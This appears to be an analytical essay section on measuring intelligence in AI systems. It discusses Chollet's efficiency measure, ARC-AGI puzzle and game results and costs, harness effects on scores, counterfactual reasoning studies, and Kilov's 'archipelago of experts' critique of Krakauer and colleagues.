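François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Krakauer and colleagues cite, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since.

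For a single task, his measure is roughly

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

The last three terms are defined using the shortest program that solves the task. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of that program someone would still have to work out after finding the shortest program that solves the training examples. Priors are the fraction the system had before training. Experience is the additional information about the program that the system got from its training data, so irrelevant or repeated data add nothing.

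A lookup table scores zero if its training data contained every sum, because there was nothing left to work out. Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and fully master a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If the first needs 0.3 of experience and the second needs 0.8, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.5.

This is the nearest existing counterpart to "more with less", since a system scores well by getting far beyond what its developers and training data gave it. But Chollet doesn't require a compact mechanism inside the system, and his formula leaves out how much computation the system uses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a language model because the score, like Choi's density, depends on finding a shortest program. Chollet therefore also designed a test meant to keep priors and experience small.

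### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, reproduces a puzzle with two example pairs. In each, the first grid contains straight red lines, and in the second a light blue diamond surrounds each line symmetrically. The solver has to notice that the lines are axes of symmetry and draw the diamonds around a new set of lines. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer with even one wrong cell counts as wrong.

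The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical. Almost everyone has this knowledge, and each puzzle gives only a few examples, so a person who solves one has learned the task from little experience. That inference is less safe for a language model, which may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

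ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but harder rules. Vahdati and colleagues put the average number of steps in a solution at 2.7, up from 1.3. Descriptions of both versions often give human performance as 100%, which means at least one person solved each puzzle. The average individual gets 76% on the first version and 60% on the second.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, designed it and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for ARC Prize's own tests and 55 private ones for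 competitions.

The designers used description length to check that the games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can form new models quickly than that it can reuse one model in many games.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, and later levels count for more. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If the median is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets (20/40)², or 25%, for that level, and one that takes 80 gets about 6%.

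Action efficiency is only a partial measure of learning efficiency, although ARC Prize's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates the two. A player who already understands a level still needs some actions to finish it. The action count also leaves out everything a model does between actions, including reasoning and using software tools. A model could compute for an hour before each move without lowering its score, so scores should be read alongside the amount of computation used.

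### Paying for scores on the puzzles

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 became the first model to score in the range of human performance on ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues list what it and later systems cost:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (preview version) | 87.5% | $4,500 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | – | – |
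| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| NVARC (competition winner) | – | – | 24.0% | $0.20 |

The cost per puzzle fell about 390-fold in the year between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Vahdati and colleagues attribute this largely to less parallel sampling, in which a model attempts the same puzzle many times and submits the most common answer. ARC Prize reported at the time that o3 had made 1,024 attempts per puzzle in its most expensive setting. Those attempts cost $4,500 in total, or about $4.40 each. A single o3 attempt therefore cost less than GPT-5.2 Pro's work on a puzzle, so these figures give little sign that reasoning itself became cheaper.

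The comparison is different for o3's cheaper setting, which made only six attempts and scored about 75%. ARC Prize first estimated its cost at about $20 per puzzle. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), uses a later estimate of $200 and notes that Gemini 3 Pro got the same score for $0.49. The cost fell by a factor of 40 to 400, and making one attempt instead of six explains at most a factor of six. The rest could come from lower prices, shorter reasoning or better models. Gemini 3 Flash reached almost 85% for $0.17, so making many attempts is no longer necessary for a high score.

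By July 2026 the puzzles were nearly too easy for models to be a useful test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

There is some evidence that models had prior experience of the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the colours as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code the benchmark uses. This suggests that ARC-AGI material was well represented in its training, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the secret test puzzles. The designers also describe how a developer could ask a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. In Chollet's formula, all of that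 would count as experience.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its designers reported a best score of 0.50% by a leading model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8% and that Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own system for managing its memory.

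The scoring rule makes this rise look more sudden than it is. A model that went from using four times as many actions as people to twice as many, and then to the same number, would score 6%, then 25%, then 100% on the levels it completed. It also gets nothing for levels it can't finish, and misunderstanding a single mechanic can keep it from completing any later level. But the scoring doesn't account for the whole rise. Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved, and The Decoder reports that it played four of them at or above human level.

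ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory system and maximum reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

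This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, but that counts only the experience the model gains during the game. The people in the study had never played the games, and presumably Astra hadn't either, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it trained on. A preview of the benchmark had been available since July 2025 and the 25 public games since March 2026, which left time to generate many more like them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

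Astra also cost more than the human players. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it covered the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. On these figures, Astra cost roughly twenty times as much as a person. The gap would be much larger if the human cost included only the energy used by the player's brain, which ARC Prize prices at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

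### One model under two conditions

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It presents each state of the game and passes the model's chosen action back. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from both. These were Astra's at each setting for how much it reasons before acting, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

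| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning switched off scored 34 points higher in the adapter (last row) than Astra with maximum reasoning did in the Standard harness. More reasoning made the runs cheaper in most cases, presumably because a model that misunderstands a game keeps making useless moves.

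Astra has the same weights in both columns, so the gap comes from how much of its earlier thinking it can still use, not from anything it learned in training. People remember their own thoughts while they play, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with human players. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same memory.

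Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses, although reports of Astra's launch often compare them, as TNW admits its own did. In the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol would also have done better with a memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol completed all six levels.

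A harness can do some of a model's work if it contains knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's own entry on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which has "maximum human intelligence" built into the harness, scored 95.3% on the public games. ARC Prize describes no such knowledge in the adapter, only the handling of memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warned that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimization, but ARC Prize's description doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3. Memory and tools alone are also not enough for a high score. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with both, scored just 5.2% on the public games in May, months before Astra's release.

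The notes Astra wrote in the Standard harness bear more directly on Krakauer and colleagues' idea of a compact model. In one game it planned a sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of different colours. Other notes recorded positions, rules and the locations of controls in the same shorthand. These notes are a set of summary variables that Astra used to play, and because the harness carries forward little else, earlier play can affect the model's next move mainly through them.

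The model did better with the adapter, which suggests that its notes left out useful information from earlier play. The notes are also text that the model produced, so researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out whether it represents a game as compactly as the notes do. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

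### Has progress been "more with more"?

Vahdati and colleagues concluded from results up to February 2026 that progress on ARC-AGI reflected "computational investment as much as architectural insight". This is close to saying that models had been doing what Krakauer and colleagues call "more with more".

Their main evidence is that scores dropped from the first version to the second, usually by a factor of two to three, whatever the method. They attribute the drop to how the systems combine operations. A solver that knows 50 operations and tries every sequence must check up to 2,500 sequences for two steps and 125,000 for three. People avoid such a large search by breaking a problem into parts. If a system had a compact set of ideas that it could combine freely, doubling the number of steps should not have lowered its score so much.

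Later results have made much of this argument out of date. Claude Opus 5 lost only seven points between the two versions. In the survey's own data, Gemini 3 Deep Think fell by only 12%, and Vahdati and colleagues acknowledge that the drop depends on scale. The second version also introduced more symbols and rules that depend on context, so the comparison does not cleanly test combining steps.

Vahdati and colleagues also cited the games, where the best system had scored 13% and no existing design explored as efficiently as humans. Astra has since explored at human efficiency. The 13% is a poor baseline for measuring progress, though. A small image-processing network that learned by trial and error scored it on a six-game preview, so it isn't comparable with the 0.50% that the best language model scored on the full benchmark.

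Higher scores cost more per puzzle, but the increase in cost was not proportional to the increase in score. Systems built for ARC Prize's 2025 competition had a total computing budget of $50, and the best one scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize considers a record at $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models scored far higher and cost several dollars per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% at $3.64 per puzzle, while an ensemble of several models scored 72.9% at $38.90.

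The argument about training data has held up best. The 2025 competition winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, and the developers of commercial models don't disclose what they used. ARC Prize's designers similarly write that the reasoning of models up to early 2026 was tied to the models' knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not. Astra's results weaken that conclusion for simple games. To test it properly, researchers would need to know what a model was trained on or give it a kind of task its developers could not have anticipated.

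### Very small solvers

Some of the most efficient ARC-AGI systems are very small. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. The network has two layers and applies them many times, improving a draft answer on each pass. Like the column method, it has a short description but uses extra computation to make up for it.

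CompressARC, a model by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has just 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle. It searches for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's examples, and that description also gives the missing answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34% of those in the easier training set.

The comparison with large models is too favourable to these systems in one respect, because their priors aren't all in their parameters. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's network to treat colours as interchangeable and to process a grid the same way when it is rotated. The Tiny Recursive Model was trained on many recoloured and rotated copies of ARC-AGI puzzles, including the worked examples from the puzzles it was later tested on. Chollet's formula would lower CompressARC's score because of its design and the Tiny Recursive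 Model's because of its training data.

Case and Danger's self-published paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describes a system that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples. The system solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), at a cost of about $0.000035 each. It relies on hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns as priors.

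Solving one family of puzzles with few resources isn't enough for intelligence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, which also requires breadth. CompressARC doesn't carry anything over even from one puzzle to the next. A solver for a different kind of task would need its own design or training, so covering more domains by adding solvers would be "more with more". Case and Danger have the best claim to some breadth, because they report that their system can also recover known differential equations from measurements, though this takes a separate version.

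A network with 7 million parameters and no knowledge of language can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1, so solving those puzzles does not require general intelligence. Large models score higher and can also write programs and summarise contracts with the same weights, but the evidence of their breadth comes from those other tasks, not from their ARC-AGI-1 scores.

### Right answers and the rules behind them

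ARC-AGI scores only the final grid, so a solver can succeed with a rule the designers never intended. Melanie Mitchell's group made this easier to study with ConceptARC, which has several puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

Suppose every example in a puzzle shows two overlapping shapes, and the rule is to remove the one on top. A model receives the colours as numbers. If the top shape has the higher number in every example, "remove the shape with the higher number" fits the examples just as well. That rule may also give the right answer on the test grid, but it doesn't depend on which shape is on top, so it would fail if the top shape had the lower number.

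In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. They asked models including o3 to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then judged whether each rule was correct and whether it captured the intended concept. Some models matched people's accuracy when the puzzles were in text form. But even the best models often gave rules based on surface patterns, and their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did.

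When the models were given images instead of text, they got far fewer grids right, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the right concept, which they then failed to apply correctly. Accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in images. Judging by its title, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning, which suggests a similar difficulty there.

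The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of the rule it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by carrying the 1 when its network was doing something else. A model solving a puzzle could likewise state the intended rule without using it, or use that rule and state a different one. Still, a model that had the intended concept would probably have mentioned it. Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their results don't show how Opus 5 or Astra solve the same puzzles.

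### Changing the alphabet

Another way to test whether a model has learned the right idea is to change a familiar problem so that the idea still works but memorized answers don't. Lewis and Mitchell did this in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), in response to a 2023 report by Webb, Holyoak and Lu that GPT-3 could solve many analogies as well as college students.

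In a typical problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must say what "i j k l" becomes. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled some letters of the alphabet, showed the solver the new order and asked the same kind of question. If l and x swap places, for example, "i j k x" becomes "i j k m", since x now comes just before m. They also replaced letters with arbitrary symbols. People did well on all the versions, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

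In a later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell found that the difference between people and models was clearest on simple letter problems and shrank on complex ones, where people did badly too. On number grids, only one of two kinds of alteration hurt the models more than people. On analogies between stories, the order of the answer choices affected the models but not people.

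Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models failed because they had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems. This suggests that GPT-4 understood the analogy, because code that finds the next letter is useless unless the model knows that it needs the next letter. It doesn't fully support the claim of human-like reasoning, since Lewis and Mitchell's human participants solved the problems without a computer. The result is also weak evidence about newer models, which reason at length before they answer and can keep track of positions in writing.

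### Carrying at nine

Arithmetic in another base fits the idea of modifying a compact method even more closely. Someone who knows column addition in base 10 can add in base 9 by changing only the limit, so that a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. To add 478 and 356 in base 9, one starts with the right column, where 8 + 6 = 14, which is one nine and 5, so one writes 5 and carries 1. The next column gives 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, which is one nine and 4, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The last column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 845.

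Wu, Qiu and colleagues included this test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), along with ten other tasks whose usual rules they changed. They checked separately that the models understood the new rules, for instance by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much worse in base 9. Worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Across the tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the familiar ones.

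Some of that loss may come from lack of practice, which slows people down too. But a system that stored carrying as a rule with an adjustable limit should have lost little. The results fit better with the collections of narrow rules that researchers have found inside models doing ordinary addition.

Early reasoning models still had a milder form of the problem. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues changed 279 difficult mathematics problems slightly, so that the original method for each no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered problems were harder, but the researchers also found that models applied familiar methods without checking whether they still suited the problem.

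In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found more favourable evidence by studying models' internal mechanisms. They gave language models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. Models that answered 7 had worked out from the examples that they should add 1 to the normal result. The researchers traced this step to a group of attention heads, each contributing part of the extra 1. The same mechanism also operated in other tasks, including addition in base 8.

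Here a model does make a small change to its existing method, using only a few examples and no further training. However, the change is less simple than carrying at 9 instead of 10, because the model does the ordinary addition first and then corrects the answer. For single digits in base 9, it just adds 1 to any sum of 9 or more. For 478 + 356, it has to add 11 to the ordinary answer of 834 to get 845, with 1 added in each column that carried. The model therefore still has to track where the carries were.

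## Is economy the right test of intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues judge language models by an economy of thought they see in people. Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that people seldom think so economically, and that a standard is too high if most human thinking fails it. His paper appears to be the only detailed response to theirs so far, and they don't seem to have answered it. Both papers are recent, and Berti and colleagues list the one by Krakauer and colleagues as forthcoming in the Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A.

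Kilov's argument has four steps:

1. Human experts mostly rely on large stores of narrow patterns, not on a few compact ideas that they adapt to new problems.
2. We call these experts intelligent anyway.
3. To be consistent, we should judge machines by the same standard.
4. A machine made of many narrow skills could therefore be generally intelligent, even if no compact ideas unify them.

He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts". It might have millions of specialised modules, such as one for diagnosing diseases of the retina and another for reading legal documents. He thinks current language models already resemble it. He accepts that the inverse square law is a genuine case of emergent intelligence, but he denies that intelligence requires that kind of economical thinking.

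### A fortress and a tumour

Kilov's best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving*, in which Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unaided, and in one unaided group only 4 of 50 did.

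Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

Kilov contrasts two of the results. Of 15 students who had met the story only as part of a memory test, 3 found the matching solution for the tumour. In a different experiment, where the researchers told students to use the story, all 10 found it, but they could also reread the story, and the experimenter reminded anyone who got stuck. A fairer comparison is within the memory experiment, where 11 of another 12 students succeeded after getting a hint that one of the stories might help.

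Both groups had remembered the story about equally well, and nearly everyone could apply its idea when given a hint. Two of the three who succeeded without a hint gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one person in 15 noticed the analogy.

Kilov attributes such failures to a lack of subject knowledge, which people need to recognise what sort of problem they are facing. This experiment gives his explanation little support, because the hint contained no medical or military information. Still, failing to notice an analogy is a limitation, since people rarely get such hints outside the laboratory.

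The rate of 3 in 15 is also at the low end. When students memorized only the fortress story, rather than that story and two unrelated ones, 41% of one group and 35% of another found the solution before any hint, and 76% of all the students had found it by the end. (Kilov gives the range as 35–43%, but the upper figure pools the groups and includes two people who solved the problem before they read the story.) Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, found that students who compared several analogous cases and then went straight to a new problem often made the connection without a hint. In other conditions, the benefit shrank sharply or disappeared.

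Krakauer and colleagues say that people can pass on a compact solution in a few words. One result from the tumour experiments, which they don't discuss, helps their case. In the memory experiment, one extra sentence of instructions raised the success rate from 20% to 92%.

### Plants and a marching band

Noticing an analogy isn't always enough to solve a problem. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, taught students to solve a problem about buying plants for a garden. Groups of 10, 4 or 5 plants leave 2 over, groups of 6 leave none, and the task is to find the smallest possible number of plants. The lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5 is 20. Adding 2 to its multiples gives 22, 42 and so on, and 42 is the first of these divisible by 6.

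The students then had to find the size of a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, and rows of 5 leave nobody. The same method starts from 24 and gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. Only 25 and 145 are divisible by 5, and 25 is too small, so the answer is 145. The researchers varied how much help they gave:

| What they told students about the garden problem | Students who used the method correctly |
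|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| It is similar | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| It is similar, and these ideas correspond | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| It is similar, and these numbers correspond | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Even students who knew which numbers matched often could not adapt the method. For example, some took multiples of 25 instead of adding 1 to multiples of 24. Kilov's point about subject knowledge is much stronger here. In a second experiment, scores on a mathematics test predicted who would transfer the method, but scores on a general analogy test did not.

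Kilov's summary, that only 50 to 68% succeeded when they knew which numbers matched, could still mislead. These percentages are for students who used the taught method, not students who got the right answer. In the first experiment, 45 of the 75 students solved the band problem, 18 of them without fully using the method. Students can also solve it by checking multiples of 12 or of 5, which takes longer. The 68% figure comes from the second experiment and is the share who used the method on at least one of two problems.

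The study also provides some evidence for the value of compact ideas. After the band problem, students wrote down what the two solutions had in common, and later they tried a harder problem of the same type. Of those who had described the shared method poorly, 20% used at least part of it on the harder problem, compared with 57% of those who gave middling descriptions and 77% of those who gave good ones. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for mathematics scores. This is what one would expect if an explicit general idea makes the next problem easier, though it doesn't prove that writing a good description caused the later success.

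### What experts carry over

The students in these studies were new to the problems, so Kilov needs separate evidence about experts, some of which comes from chess. Strong players remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but he notes that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. He reads this as a sign that experts depend on familiar patterns. The result fits equally well with experts using compact ideas, because no summary can shorten an arrangement that has no regularities. A player who remembers a castled king and its pawns as one unit gains nothing from that unit on a random board, however many such units she knows.

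Surgery looks like a better example. Kilov reports that skill at one operation does not carry over even to closely related ones. In one study he cites, earlier use of a virtual-reality simulator predicted surgeons' scores on it, but years of practice and the number of keyhole operations completed did not. But he also cites a study in which simulator scores were a poor guide to performance on patients. If the simulator is so unlike surgery, surgeons' failure to excel at it is weak evidence about whether they can transfer their skills to similar operations.

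Kilov's evidence from bridge and accounting is more persuasive. When researchers arbitrarily changed the rules of bridge, more expert players found it harder to adapt. Expert accountants also had more trouble than novices when a new tax law replaced an old one. These tests resemble the one in which GPT-4 had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and they suggest that people can also perform much worse when a familiar rule changes. But Kilov doesn't say how long the trouble lasted, so it's unclear whether the experts needed only a short time to readjust or had to relearn the task.

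Kilov also cites a 1998 chess match in which Garry Kasparov and his opponent could both use computers. Kasparov had beaten the same man 4–0 a month earlier, but this time he only drew 3–3. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's dominance had rested mainly on recognising patterns and calculating quickly. Kasparov himself said the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Calculating tactics means working through moves and replies rather than looking up stored patterns, so the match is weak evidence that his skill depended on a large store of narrow patterns.

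Scientific discovery is the hardest case for Kilov, because it includes the inverse square law. He argues that scientists who make several breakthroughs may simply have been lucky, like people who toss a long run of coins and get mostly heads. He says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin twenty times, about ten will get at least fifteen heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point. But luck in finding an idea does not make the idea less economical. Every later physicist can learn the inverse square law from a page of a textbook, however many failed attempts came before it.

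Krakauer and colleagues allow for this when they describe human cultural evolution as the transmission of more effective and compact symbols and procedures. Kilov uses Gick and Holyoak's experiments to show how rarely people notice analogies, but their paper opens with scientific theories founded on analogies, including the planetary model of the atom and the "billiard ball" model of gases. Such an analogy can change how other people think even if only one person in a million notices it.

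Kilov has shown that expertise is often narrow. He has less evidence that experts *mostly* rely on separate patterns, since several of his examples would look the same if experts used a smaller number of general ideas within their own field.

### Is narrow skill intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues could accept everything Kilov reports about experts and still reject his conclusion. In their paper, they say that we don't mistake people's impressive capabilities for intelligence, and they reserve the word for a more general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and with little effort. On this view, skill at a single operation is a capability, like the calculator's arithmetic.

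Kilov anticipates one version of this reply, that surgery is a matter of motor control and not of abstract reasoning. He points out that John Krakauer himself, in a 2013 paper with the philosopher Jason Stanley, argued against any sharp line between practical skill and knowledge of facts. This answers someone who excludes surgery because it is manual, but not someone who excludes it because it is narrow.

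However, reserving the word "intelligence" for economy may exclude most of what surgeons, accountants and chess masters do at work. The term would then cover far less than it does in ordinary speech, and "language models are not intelligent" would be a much milder criticism than it sounds.

Kilov's comparison is weakest on learning. He says that experts build their skills through long practice at particular tasks, but the same person could have trained as a surgeon, an accountant or a bridge player, and could still learn something new. Most of his evidence is about how far existing skills transfer, whereas Chollet's measure, for example, is about the ability to acquire new ones. If developers had to build each module of an archipelago, the machine would have skills but lack that ability. This criticism would not apply to a system that trained its own modules from little experience.

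Tasks that combine several skills raise another problem. A million modules can form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could build a separate module for every pair. The machine would need a general way to choose modules and pass results between them. Choosing well means noticing which skill is relevant, which most of the students given the fortress story failed to do. Kilov describes the connections between his islands as tenuous, but a machine with only tenuous connections would struggle with any job that needed several islands at once.

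### What evolution paid for

People may seem economical only because a child starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts with random weights. Krakauer and colleagues concede in passing that evolution has never selected language models for efficiency, but they don't work out what a fair comparison would include.

The answer depends on which resource one counts. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it would fit into roughly 750 megabytes, while the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla take up 140 gigabytes. By description length, then, people inherit little through their genes. An adult's brain contains far more information than the genome, but the rest comes from development and experience. However, it took an enormous number of lives and deaths to produce that genome, and if those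 count, the claim that people need less experience than models looks much weaker.

A full count would also include more on the models' side. People wrote the models' training text, so the models benefit from evolution and thousands of years of culture without repeating either. The developers' choices of network design and training procedure would count too.

For many purposes, it is more useful to compare the resources an existing brain and an existing model each need to learn the next task. When either learns to add in base 9, carrying at 9 instead of 10, the resources already used by evolution or the model's original training don't increase. The objection therefore undermines sweeping claims about how economical humans are overall, but it doesn't settle how efficiently each can adapt now.

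### The price of breadth

A broad system may look inefficient at any single task because it contains so much the task doesn't need. Kilov compares expertise to a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife but is useless for nearly everything else.

The effect can be large with Choi's intelligence density, which is measured on one domain but divided by the description length of the whole system. The column method of addition has a description of 1,000 bits and a density of 0.02 on three-digit sums. Suppose a system contains that method and 9,999 others of the same length for unrelated subjects. Its description is 10 million bits, so its density on sums falls to 0.000002, about the same as that of a lookup table, even though it still adds by the same method.

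The remedy is to count what the system can do in all its subjects. If each method covers as much as the one for addition, the density returns to 0.02. If all the methods also shared 500 of their 1,000 bits, the whole description would shrink to about 5 million bits and the density would double to 0.04. Breadth therefore makes an economical general system look uneconomical only when one scores it on one subject at a time.

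The calculation also helps show where the disagreement with Kilov lies. An archipelago whose modules shared nothing could grow indefinitely while its density stayed at 0.02, so it would be doing more with more, however good each module was.

### If it works, does it matter how?

A patient who gets the right diagnosis has little reason to care whether the machine used one idea or a million. Likewise, if a system breaks into a computer network, the network's owner suffers the same loss however the system works internally. Kilov makes this point about benefits when he says that an archipelago would be an intelligence worth having.

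This objection seems right for tasks that people have already tested thoroughly, but the best reply concerns tasks they haven't. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish performance (how well a system does on a task) from competence (the underlying ability). A model can get the right answers because the questions resemble its training text, then fail when someone changes them trivially. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. They recommend controlled experiments and studies of internal mechanisms because scores alone can overstate or understate competence. For example, someone who knows whether a machine adds by looking up sums in a table or by working column by column can predict how it will handle longer numbers.

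A machine also needs some economy to have broad abilities. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Choi calculates that storing one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine with such broad abilities must therefore exploit some regularities. This rules out pure memorization, but not Kilov's archipelago, since each module could generalize within its own subject.

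Millière and Buckner also identify a mistake that sceptics make, the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. Krakauer and colleagues come close to this when they say there is little reason to expect intelligence from systems trained to reach benchmark targets. Yet natural selection, which rewarded survival and reproduction, produced people who do physics.

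### The word and the measurement

Kilov agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that people have a great deal of narrow skill and sometimes unify distant subjects with one idea. They disagree about which of these to call intelligence. No experiment can settle this disagreement, so someone who understood every mechanism inside a language model could still side with either view on whether to call the model intelligent.

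How far skills transfer is a different question, and researchers can measure it. Novick and Holyoak's design would work for language models if the problems were ones the models hadn't already learned to solve. Researchers could show a model a worked example from one subject, set it a related problem from another, and add hints in stages. If the model succeeds only after it is told that the example is relevant, it can apply the idea but doesn't recognize when to use it. If it still fails after it is told exactly how the parts of the two problems correspond, it has trouble adapting the method. Using examples from increasingly distant subjects would show how quickly the benefit fades, and people could take the same test.

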